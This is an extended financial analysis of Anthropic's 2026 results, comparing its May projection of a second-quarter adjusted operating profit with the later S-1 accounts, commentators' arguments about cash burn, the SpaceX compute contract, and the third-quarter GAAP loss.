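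Anthropic's warning about the rest of the year followed from its contracts. On the day the Journal published the projection, SpaceX disclosed in its stock-market filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, about 60% of Anthropic's total expected compute spending in the second quarter. The projected profit included only part of this cost because SpaceX was charging less in May and June while it brought the capacity online. If Anthropic spent 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need $6.7 billion of revenue a quarter to cover the full SpaceX payments, considerably more than its total revenue from January to March.

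Curry thought it would be surprising if Anthropic kept making quarterly profits. He pointed out that Amazon and Google had invested in the company on condition that it spend some of the money on their cloud services. This is a fair reason to expect higher spending but not necessarily losses, because Anthropic could sell most of the added capacity if customers kept running into limits. Profit in any later quarter would depend on whether sales grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had just ordered.

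### One quarter against a full year

PYMNTS called the projection a "sharp reversal" of the 2028 guidance. The two statements are about different things.

| | 2028 guidance | May 2026 projection |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic gave it | Summer 2025 | May 2026 |
| Period | A full year | Three months |
| Measure | Break-even, either in operating profit or in cash | Adjusted operating profit |
| Pay in shares | Unclear | Excluded |
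| How far ahead | More than two years | About six weeks before the quarter ended |
| Result expected | About zero | $559 million |

Measured by a single quarter, Anthropic became profitable roughly two years early. A company that improves steadily and breaks even over 2028 as a whole would lose money early in the year and make money later. Its first profitable quarter would come around the middle of 2028, two years after the one Anthropic projected. Spending on compute is uneven, so a profitable quarter could have come some months sooner even if everything had gone to plan. But the plan for 2026 was to burn about a third of revenue, so nobody reading it would have expected an operating profit that spring.

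The claim is wrong if "profitable" means profitable for a full year. In May, Anthropic projected its first quarterly operating profit, for the second quarter, and warned investors that the profit might not last. It did not tell them it would make a profit for 2026 as a whole. Since the second quarter was to be its first with an operating profit, it had lost money in the first. To make a profit for the year, it would have to earn enough in the other three quarters to cover that loss while paying for the SpaceX data centres in full. An investor who believed the May projection could still have expected the first profitable year to be 2028.

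The projection also included little information about cash. If the 2028 guidance meant that Anthropic would stop burning cash, an adjusted operating profit in one quarter would not by itself mean that it had reached that goal.

Calling the profit "early" also implies that a company becomes profitable at a single turning point, and Amodei told Patel in February that he did not think the AI industry worked that way. He said people imagine a business that invests for years, grows large and then becomes profitable. Patel concluded that a shortage of compute might push a lab into profit, and that the lab might then spend the money on more compute and return to making losses. Amodei replied that a lab that predicted demand correctly every year would be profitable every year, provided that it earned a gross margin of more than 50% and spent about half its compute on research.

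The May projection can't settle which of them is right, because Anthropic had misjudged demand. A better test would be a period when the compute it ordered in response to the surge had arrived and customers could use as much as they wanted.

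## The claim that generative AI was leaving its cash-burn phase

Commentators drew conclusions from the May projection before there had been a quarter with ample compute. That month CMC Markets, an online trading broker, called Anthropic's expected operating profit a sign that generative AI "may be moving beyond the pure cash-burn phase". Anthropic's statement was much narrower and covered only its own results over three months.

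CMC Markets argued that Anthropic earns more per user than OpenAI because it sells mostly to businesses, while OpenAI has to run its models for a huge number of people who pay little or nothing. CMC Markets also took the fall in Anthropic's compute cost ratio as evidence that growth was improving the economics of the business as well as its sales. It said that if Anthropic could keep this up, the company might offer "a template for how the broader sector eventually matures".

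The article is a weak source. It took its figures from a Polish article about the forecasts, so its readers got leaked numbers at third hand. Brokers like CMC Markets earn money when clients trade, so they benefit from exciting market news, although CMC Markets had no obvious reason to prefer good news about Anthropic to bad. The article also hedged almost every sentence. Its argument can still be judged separately, and it holds only if the projection came true, the operating profit meant an end to cash burn, the quarter was part of a trend, and other AI companies could do the same.

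### From a projection to a result

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, attacked the projection the day after it appeared. Zitron, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, objected to the timing of the leak, during a funding round, and pointed out that the Wall Street Journal did not know what accounting methods Anthropic had used. He guessed that Anthropic might be counting prepaid tokens as revenue before delivering them, or might have cut back on training. (He also treated operating profit as the same thing as EBITDA.)

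Zitron doubted the revenue too. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a court filing that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. But press reports put revenue for 2025 alone at $4.5 billion, and Zitron estimated that January and February added about $2.75 billion, for a total of more than $7 billion. He could not believe that Rao would understate the size of the business to a court while trying to show how much it stood to lose. It is fair to find this odd, but Rao's statement would still be true if revenue were $7 billion. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) responded to people who thought the revenue was invented that inventing it would be securities fraud and that audited accounts would soon follow.

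Zitron's record is a reason for caution about his predictions, though his questions about the accounting still needed answers. In April, The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compared his March 2024 article, which asked whether AI had already peaked, with one from April 2026 saying the bubble was starting to unwind.

In August, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported from documents for prospective investors that revenue had beaten the projection and that adjusted operating income was positive. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 had been $787 million. The figures were preliminary and came from Anthropic, but they covered a completed quarter and so were no longer a forecast. The report did not give the size of the operating income. An optimist could reasonably treat the adjusted profit as real by then, though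 it was not yet a profit under GAAP.

### From operating profit to cash

CMC Markets wrote about cash burn but cited an operating profit rather than a cash figure. Gerut (2026) noted in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that an operating profit is not a net profit either. Anthropic's last reported cash forecast, from December 2025, showed the company burning cash through 2027 even if sales were very strong. Eight days after the profit projection became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion, more than 100 times the projected profit. A company that expected to fund itself from earnings would not obviously need that much.

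There were decent replies to this. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and rents most of its chips, which both save cash in the short run. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, described an arrangement in which "everyone else owns the iron and Anthropic takes the margin". If Zitron was right that large customers were paying in advance, those payments would have increased Anthropic's cash at once, however it booked the revenue. A big reserve also makes sense for a company whose chief executive thinks one wrong forecast of demand could ruin it.

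These replies make it plausible that Anthropic generated cash in the second quarter, but CMC Markets could not verify this. Even if it did, a large deposit on a data centre could use up more cash than the quarter had produced.

### From one quarter to a trend

Karen Kwok did not dispute the projected profit in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, written on 27 May. Kwok wrote that Anthropic had shown how quickly demand for a language model can appear, but that it would be dangerous to assume the demand would last. Large companies were still experimenting. Uber had used up its AI budget for the year by April, and Microsoft was cutting back on Claude Code. Kwok preferred to annualise revenue from the whole first half of 2026, which gave about $31 billion, a third less than the run-rate Anthropic announced on 28 May.

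Some of the spring's usage was wasteful. *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era* (Thompson, 2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which companies such as Meta ranked employees by how many tokens they used, which encouraged them to use more whatever the results. One consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of generative AI, argued in August that the second quarter was the peak of this fad. According to DeLong's summary in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, Marcus also thought that the quarter came just before Chinese models and a price war began to take business away, and that unusual demand from SpaceX had inflated Anthropic's revenue.

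Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thought the panic over bills was a normal stage of adoption. He told Thompson that companies spend too little on a new technology, then too much, then cut back too far, repeating this until they find the right balance. Agents had been in wide use for only about five months. O'Laughlin expected AI to become a permanent operating cost, as information technology had. His own firm's spending on Claude had reached an annual rate of nearly $11 million, which gave him first-hand experience of the problem but also a reason to believe the money was well spent.

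In July his colleagues Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) went further in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, forecasting a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion (Patel here is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Amodei). DeLong reconstructed their reasoning from the firm's other publications. In his reconstruction, newer chips and better software had raised Anthropic's gross margin on running its models from about 38% to more than 70% within a year. Chips would stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, so Anthropic could set prices by the value of the work instead of the cost of delivering it. With an operating margin of 10%, quarterly revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion would be enough to produce the forecast profit. DeLong also assumed that selling through Amazon spared Anthropic from large fixed contracts for compute, but Anthropic had signed several.

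The forecast impressed DeLong because he had seen no path to lasting high profits for either Anthropic or OpenAI when he wrote about them on 1 June (DeLong 2026). He now called the likely third-quarter profit "a real shock".

Anthropic itself expected to be profitable in the third quarter, on the same measure as in the second, according to an August Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Its run-rate revenue had reached $65 billion in July, which is hard to reconcile with a fad that ended in June. Growth had slowed sharply, however, from about 44% a month between the end of 2025 and mid-May to about 14% a month from then until the end of July. Even the slower rate would multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. But the second-quarter profit came from sales growing faster than Anthropic had planned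 for when it ordered compute, and a slowdown makes that less likely to happen again.

Zitron's best argument was about costs. He concluded from SpaceX's reduced fee in May and June that the discount had produced the profit and that the underlying business had not changed. The full fee for the two months would have been $2.5 billion, so a 22% discount would have been worth $559 million, the entire projected profit. The profit may well have depended on the discount. But the underlying business would be unchanged only if the full fee pushed compute costs back up to 71 cents per dollar of revenue, which would require a discount of about 65%. Zitron did not know the size of the discount. SpaceX was also still bringing the capacity online, and to the extent that the lower fee reflected the missing capacity, it was not a subsidy.

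Prices were a more serious worry by the end of the summer. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, tracks what its business customers pay for AI. In August Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best and most expensive model, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses would pay. OpenAI cut the price of its leading model by 20%, and Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, welcomed the start of a price war.

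By early September the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41%, from its March peak of $1.15 to 68 cents. Customers would have to buy about 70% more tokens for the labs' revenue to stay level. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* also found that the heaviest spenders had cut back in August, although it acknowledged that many engineers were on holiday. The fall in price overstates the damage to margins, because part of it came from customers switching to smaller models, which are presumably cheaper to run. Prices had also peaked before the second quarter began, so their fall did not prevent Anthropic's most successful quarter up to then.

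Marcus's other objection was that models go out of date within months, so training is a recurring cost. He was responding to the investor Gavin Baker's claim that Anthropic made money on every token. It is a good answer to Baker, but the May projection had already deducted training costs. DeLong also doubted that rapid obsolescence supported the pessimists' case. He argued that if labs have to keep training because each model is much better than the last, customers should be willing to pay for the improvement, or find enough new uses for it that sales grow.

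Evidence from August could not show whether the second quarter was a peak. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compared the boom in coding agents with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in the first year and threefold in the next. Growth may slow in the same way unless AI becomes good enough at some other kind of work to set off another surge.

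### From one company to an industry

Other labs could follow Anthropic's example only if they could copy its mix of customers, and some were a long way from doing so. Kwok noted that Elon Musk's xAI had spent $2.4 billion on research and development in the first quarter, about three times its revenue. OpenAI and Google each had around 900 million users, but Curry reported in May that both were directing new products at businesses. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, an investment firm, told Gerut that OpenAI could try to earn more from consumers through advertising and paid subscriptions. If that worked, OpenAI could become profitable without following Anthropic's example.

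Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two labs' coding tools as minimal, and says that OpenAI's does the same tasks more cheaply. About 4% of each lab's business customers were cancelling every month at the start of 2026. If that rate held for a year and applied equally to all customers, a lab would lose nearly 40% of them. Gerut calls business customers "stickier" than consumers, but these figures suggest they are not very loyal. Easy switching helps a rival copy Anthropic's business and makes it harder for either company to keep its prices up.

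According to Fortune (2026), the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of the two labs' revenue from businesses. In July those companies spent around $8,000 per employee on AI, while the median company in Ramp's data spent $11.95. To match Anthropic's economics, a lab therefore has to win over a small group of very heavy users, and there may not be enough of them to support several labs.

Most of Ramp's figures suggest that Anthropic's gain was not OpenAI's loss. The April figures do look like a transfer of customers, since the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points to 34.4% while OpenAI's fell by 2.9 points to 32.3%. But Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 79% of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI. About 41% of the businesses that paid either lab that month paid both. By May the share was 52%, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a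 new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The same article reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, so some had perhaps moved most of their work to Claude while keeping an old subscription. By July both labs had a larger share of businesses than in April.

Revenue figures support this reading. You and Bye put the two labs' combined run-rate revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic accounted for most of the increase, but OpenAI's run-rate revenue also roughly doubled, to more than $40 billion. The comparison favors Anthropic because it counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns a stake in OpenAI, told Gerut that no lab had enough compute to serve all the others' customers even if they wanted to switch.

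AI labs could still compete away each other's profits even when they aren't taking each other's revenue. A business that pays two labs can compare their prices on every task, so if one lab cuts its prices, the other has to follow or risk losing work. The industry could then end up in what DeLong calls the "Airline Scenario", providing an enormously useful service that earns its providers almost nothing. DeLong admits that he simply assumes models will become a commodity, and that he was once just as pessimistic about Google and Facebook.

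Evans compares AI labs with chip manufacturers. As the cost of a leading chip factory has risen, the number of companies that can afford to compete at the cutting edge has fallen from dozens to one, TSMC of Taiwan, which is very profitable. If AI goes the same way, Anthropic's profit could be an early sign of which companies will survive. The survivors would be profitable partly because the others had dropped out, so Anthropic's profit would not show that the other labs could become profitable too.

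CMC Markets also wrote about generative AI as a whole, which includes the companies that own the data centres. When a lab rents its compute, the data centre's owner has to pay for the buildings and chips. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller's argument*, points to Oracle, which had taken on $248 billion of data-centre leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often last five. He also cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to justify the industry's spending on compute, and will fall $800 billion short. Evans replied to comparisons with the fibre-optic bubble of the 1990s that telecoms companies had built far ahead of demand, whereas in 2026 demand for AI was far ahead of supply. Oracle would need that to remain roughly true through several rounds of contract renewals.

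## What the accounts showed for the second quarter

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, five months after the $559 million projection became public. For April to June, it reported revenue of $11,555 million and an operating profit of $974 million under GAAP. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes these figures from the amended filing. Anthropic beat its projection even though GAAP deducts pay in shares, which the projection left out. Williams calls this the company's first operating profit. It is also the only one in the seven quarters Anthropic has disclosed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a return to an operating loss in the third quarter.

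### How the earlier figures held up

The preliminary numbers from August were accurate. They also included first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which matches the $4,731 million in the filing. Press reports in May had put it slightly too high, at $4.8 billion.

Run-rate revenue was also a fair guide to the quarter. The run-rate Anthropic announced in May, about halfway through the quarter, was just over $47 billion, and four times the quarter's revenue is $46.2 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) had predicted that the gap between the run-rate and the GAAP figure would be the most discussed line in the filing. A gap this small is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the spring's sales were invented.

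At a developer conference in May, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth and had seen eightyfold in the first quarter, Analytics Drift reported. Revenue that quarter was about 2.3 times the $2,040 million of the previous three months, a pace that would multiply revenue only about 29 times in a year. Amodei was presumably talking about run-rate revenue, which had roughly tripled since the end of December and would grow 81-fold in a year if it tripled every quarter.

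The second-quarter accounts are unaudited, as Rijo notes of all the interim statements.

### From GAAP profit to adjusted profit

Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Since it made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it must have lost $1,667 million in the first quarter, or 35 cents per dollar of revenue. The second-quarter profit offset less than three-fifths of that loss. In the first half of 2025, the operating loss was $2.14 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

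Anthropic calculates its adjusted operating profit by adding back share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, mainly charges for matching employees' donations. This adjusted profit was $1.62 billion for the half-year. Sacra puts the adjusted margin for the second quarter at 19%, or about $2.2 billion in profit, and reports that revenue was 2.08 times the cost of compute and infrastructure. These figures are enough to reconstruct both quarters.

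| $ million | January to March | April to June | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,286 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −3,390 | −5,555 | −8,945 |
| All other operating costs | −3,008 | −5,026 | −8,034 |
| **GAAP operating profit or loss** | **−1,667** | **974** | **−693** |
| Pay in shares and non-cash donations, added back | +1,092 | +1,221 | +2,313 |
| **Adjusted operating profit or loss** | **−575** | **2,195** | **1,620** |

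The quarterly figures for costs and adjusted profit are approximate because they are calculated from rounded ratios. A margin rounded to 19%, for example, could mean an adjusted profit of anywhere from $2.14 billion to $2.25 billion. Franzen reports that the half-year's other operating costs included $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else.

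The costs that Anthropic adds back hardly grew between the two quarters, while revenue more than doubled. These costs fell from about 23% of revenue to 11%, which by itself improved the GAAP margin by roughly 12 percentage points. This part of the improvement came from staff and share awards, which did not have to grow as fast as sales, rather than from compute.

Leaving out the donations is easier to justify than leaving out the pay in shares, because Anthropic could stop matching donations without having to pay its engineers more cash. Some of them probably regard the matching as part of their package, though.

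### The result against the May projection

The $2.2 billion and May's $559 million are comparable only if they exclude the same costs. Both figures deduct the cost of training models and exclude pay in shares. But reports of the May projection did not mention charitable contributions, so Anthropic may have counted them as a cost in May and excluded them in October.

In the least favourable case for Anthropic, all of the $1.2 billion it added back was donations, and the projection had deducted every donation. The comparable result would then be the GAAP profit of $974 million, still 74% above the projection. So Anthropic beat its forecast by between $415 million and $1.6 billion.

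The true figure is probably near the top of that range. In the third quarter Anthropic added back about $3.1 billion, including $2.0 billion for donations, so share-based pay was presumably about $1.1 billion. If share-based pay was similar in the second quarter, it made up nearly all of the $1.2 billion.

If Anthropic had only met its projection, it would have had an operating loss under GAAP. Subtracting about $1.1 billion of share-based pay from the projected adjusted profit of $559 million gives a loss of more than $500 million. Investors who heard "first operating profit" in May and assumed it meant profit under GAAP turned out to be right, but only because the quarter went much better than Anthropic had told them to expect.

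The next table divides the $1.6 billion between its causes, assuming that the definitions match.

| Second quarter of 2026, $ million | Projected in May | Result | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10,900 | 11,555 | +655 |
| Compute | −6,104 | −5,555 | +549 |
| Other costs, adjusted basis | −4,237 | −3,805 | +432 |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **559** | **2,195** | **+1,636** |

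Higher revenue accounts for about 40% of the difference, lower compute spending for a third, and lower spending on everything else for the rest. The figure for other spending is the least certain because it would include any change in how donations are treated.

The compute figures seem comparable, since Anthropic told investors in May that it had spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, and the filing implies 72 cents. For the second quarter, Anthropic projected 56 cents and spent 48. At 56 cents per dollar of actual revenue, compute would have cost about $900 million more.

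Anthropic may not have chosen to spend less. Franzen reports a warning in the S-1 that the company has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply, and that its contracts do not guarantee delivery on the schedule it prefers. When a data centre opens a month late, its tenant pays a month less rent. Customers were running into usage limits that quarter, so Anthropic would probably have spent some of the unspent $549 million on more computing power if it had been available.

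Anthropic's compute costs fell quickly relative to its revenue. Over the first nine months of 2025, the company spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue. For the last quarter of that year, Tully gives two conflicting figures for the same measure, 67 cents of revenue per dollar of compute and an efficiency ratio of 0.69. These put compute costs at $1.49 or $1.45 per dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, they had fallen to 48 cents.

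Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first quarter and the second. The company spent about 32 cents of each additional dollar on compute and 28 cents on other costs, and kept the remaining 40 cents as adjusted profit. That 40% share is more than twice its average adjusted margin for the quarter.

### An $80.7 billion loss with little cash behind it

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.748 billion, about 117 times its operating loss. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion to non-cash changes in the fair value of the notes and some other financing instruments.

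The charge was so large because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in late May. For a note that converts into 1% of the shares, that rise adds $5.85 billion to the loss, ignoring the new shares issued in between.

The rest of the gap is smaller and also mostly non-cash. In the cash-flow statement, Franzen found another $8.72 billion of charges on other financial instruments. The operating loss and the two non-cash charges add up to about $81.8 billion, some $1.1 billion more than the net loss. Anthropic must therefore have had about $1.1 billion of other income, presumably in large part interest on its savings.

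Commentators disagreed about whether these accounts showed that Anthropic was profitable. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), which reported the updated figures in November, described profit as "still elusive" and gave a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was the accounting adjustment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", citing its positive cash flow and arguing that the notes were already effectively converted.

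Mowshowitz is right that the revaluation is a poor guide to how the business is doing. Once the notes become shares, Anthropic will no longer owe anything on them and will stop recording gains and losses as their value changes. But the other shareholders will bear a cost, because noteholders will receive shares worth far more than they lent and everyone else will own a smaller part of the company. Calling Anthropic profitable for the half-year as a whole also goes too far. It was profitable on its adjusted measure and generated cash, but under GAAP it made an operating loss even before any charge for the notes.

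### Cash in the first half

Anthropic's operating activities brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. The company spent $482 million on equipment and buildings, according to Tully, so its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion. For these six months, at least, Anthropic had left the cash-burn phase that CMC Markets described. In December 2025, the company had expected to burn cash through 2027 even in the best case.

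Some of this cash may not recur, because Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to when customers paid it and when it paid suppliers. Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted operating profit, and the difference must come from timing, interest and depreciation. Without that difference, free cash flow would have been about $1.1 billion.

Capital spending was only about 3% of revenue, which made Tully do "a double take". Anthropic was renting most of its chips, though it has since begun to buy some.

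Anthropic's savings came mainly from investors rather than from its positive cash flow. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and the funding round announced in May had brought in $65 billion. Still, Anthropic had used up little of what investors gave it. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left. It reportedly burned $5.6 billion of the $10 billion difference in 2024 alone.

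### What could have flattered the quarter

#### The SpaceX discount

Zitron had argued in May that SpaceX's reduced fee for May and June produced the projected profit. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* urged readers to look at the footnotes before calling the quarter a turning point.

If SpaceX took 39% or more off the full two-month fee of $2.5 billion, the discount was worth at least as much as the $974 million GAAP profit. The discount would have to be 88% to equal the adjusted profit. So the GAAP profit may have depended on SpaceX's introductory terms, while the adjusted profit probably did not.

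Part of any discount may merely have reflected capacity that was not yet running. The discount also can't explain why Anthropic beat its forecast, because SpaceX had agreed to the lower rate before the forecast became public, and Anthropic would have had good reason to include it.

How much the discount lowered the reported cost depends on the accounting. Under GAAP, a company generally spreads the cost of a lease evenly over its term, so two discounted months at the start of a three-year lease would barely lower expenses in the lease's first quarter. But either side can end this contract with 90 days' notice, which may make the term too short to spread the cost much, and a contract for computing services may not count as a lease at all. Before the filing, Augment Pulse had listed the accounting for this contract among the questions that only the S-1 could answer.

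#### Sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 this way and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records the sale either gross, as $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, or net, as $80 of revenue. Under accounting rules, the method depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reported in June that Anthropic was understood to record some of these sales gross, while OpenAI recorded certain cloud sales net.

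The choice changes revenue and every ratio that depends on it, but it can't turn a loss into a profit. Anthropic is left with $80 before its other costs in both cases, so the $974 million would be the same.

The accounts put an upper limit on the effect of gross accounting. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half. Cloud companies did not receive all of it, because the same line covers advertising and sales staff. If they had, net revenue would have been $13.1 billion instead of $16.3 billion, and compute costs would have risen from 55 cents to 68 cents per dollar of revenue. The adjusted margin would have risen from 10% to 12%, because profit would be the same on less revenue. Gross accounting therefore makes Anthropic look bigger and more efficient in its use of compute, but slightly less profitable.

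It matters most in comparisons with OpenAI. It affects quarter-to-quarter growth much less, as long as the share of sales through cloud companies stays about the same.

#### The 80% margin

According to Dina, newspapers in September quoted a gross margin of 80% for Anthropic, a figure that left out training costs and payments to distribution partners.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated in June that the second-quarter gross margin would be about 44%. That is the share of revenue left after the 56 cents per dollar that Anthropic expected to spend on compute of all kinds. The same calculation using actual spending gives 52%.

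The gap between 80% and 52% gives a rough idea of what Anthropic spends on research. If the 80% margin applied to the second quarter, serving customers cost at most 20 cents per dollar of revenue. Total compute cost 48 cents, so at least 28 cents, or about $3.2 billion, went on computing for training and research. That would be nearly three-fifths of all compute spending, somewhat more than the half that Amodei had told Patel was reasonable. This estimate also weakens Zitron's guess that Anthropic made its profit by cutting back on training, although Anthropic could have cut training from a higher level and still spent that much.

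The second-quarter margin was 80% after deducting only the cost of answering customers, 52% after all compute costs, and 19% after everything except share-based pay and donations. The operating margin under GAAP was 8%.

#### Who the revenue came from

Gary Marcus argued in August that unusual demand from SpaceX had inflated Anthropic's sales. According to Sacra, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so SpaceX bought at most $3.3 billion of Anthropic's services in that time. Revenue grew by more than $30 billion compared with the same months of 2025. SpaceX could still have raised sales in one quarter, because the limit applies to the nine months as a whole. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, so losing any of them would noticeably reduce sales.

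Zitron had also suspected that Anthropic was counting prepaid tokens as revenue before delivering them, which GAAP does not allow. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet recorded as revenue, nearly as much as its revenue for the quarter. That backlog suggests that it was not simply recording contracts as revenue when customers signed them.

Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, Sacra reports. If the same share applied to the second quarter, those customers paid between $580 million and $810 million. Cutting them off would save little on compute in the short run, since Anthropic has already paid for the chips. If it had cut them off at the start of April and found no other buyers for the capacity, its GAAP operating profit would have been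 between $165 million and $400 million.

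## The third-quarter loss and the test of a full year

Anthropic's first operating profit was followed by another loss. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, added accounts for July to September, which show revenue of $16,956 million, operating expenses of about $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million under GAAP. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter, which was still fast but slower than the previous quarter's 144%.

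On 14 October, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and that it had made an adjusted profit (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Both statements were accurate, but the GAAP loss did not become public until 19 days later.

### What the two causes explain

Anthropic attributed the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The two items total more than 12 times the loss, so the attribution needs some interpretation.

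Without the $2.0 billion charge for donations, Anthropic would have had a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue. Its margin in the second quarter, which probably included very little for donations, was 8.4%.

The $5.0 billion is harder to interpret because it is the whole price of the short-term capacity. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, calls it a charge, which makes it sound like a one-off expense. (The article also misprints the operating loss as $536 million.) But Anthropic used this capacity and would have paid something for it under a long contract too, so only the premium was avoidable. If short-term compute cost 13% more than long-term compute, the premium was about $570 million, enough to account for the entire loss; at 50% more, it was $1.7 billion.

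Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit even after paying for all the short-term compute. Without the premium, it would also have avoided a loss, provided the premium was more than about 13%. Headlines such as the one on MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) blamed only the computing bill and left out the donation charge.

The next table compares the two quarters. The figures for adjusted profit and for other costs are approximate because they come from rounded margins.

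| $ million | April to June | July to September | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | +5,401 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −5,555 | −9,900 | −4,345 |
| Other costs, adjusted basis | −3,805 | −4,513 | −708 |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **2,195** | **2,543** | **+348** |
| Pay in shares and non-cash donations | −1,221 | −3,110 | −1,889 |
| **GAAP operating profit or loss** | **974** | **−567** | **−1,541** |

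Adjusted profit rose to about $2.5 billion, so the swing from profit to loss came entirely from costs that Anthropic excludes from that figure. Donations made up nearly all of the increase in those costs.

Adjusted profit rose so little because of compute spending. Of each additional dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 80 cents on compute and 13 cents on other costs, and kept 6 cents, compared with 40 cents between the first quarter and the second. Compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, which alone would have cut the adjusted margin by ten percentage points. Other costs grew more slowly than revenue, which offset about six points of that, so the margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to short-term compute, which is plausible because a premium of only 16% would have been enough to account for it.

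Anthropic presumably matches donations with shares, so the charge is a cost to its other shareholders even though it used no cash. But the charge is a poor measure of whether selling access to Claude is profitable, because it depends on how much employees give away and what the shares are worth.

Anthropic said that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts also lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, and the company would have roughly broken even under GAAP. But usage would probably have been lower at the old prices, so the cuts probably reduced revenue by less than $600 million.

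The cuts reduced revenue by about 3.4%, much less than the 41% drop Ramp found in the average price businesses paid for tokens between March and early September. Ramp's average covers a longer period and includes other labs. It also falls when customers switch to smaller models, an effect that Anthropic's $600 million figure does not appear to include.

### Why compute costs more at short notice

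Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, as Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on*. When customers or researchers need more than it has ordered, it has to buy what is available. In the third quarter it spent as much on short-term capacity as on everything it had arranged in advance.

A data centre's owner has good reason to charge a short-term tenant more. If a data centre costs $5 billion and its chips last five years, the owner can cover that cost by charging a five-year tenant $1 billion a year, ignoring interest and running costs. A tenant who wants only the first year leaves the owner with ageing chips to rent out for another four. If the owner expects to rent them for $850 million a year, or $3.4 billion in total, the first tenant has to pay the remaining $1.6 billion. An expected 15% fall in later rents therefore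 makes the first year 60% more expensive. The owner will also find it harder to borrow money for the building without a long contract.

Scarcity raises the price further. Most capacity is already leased when it opens, so several labs may bid for what little remains, and a lab that is turning customers away cannot wait a year for a better offer.

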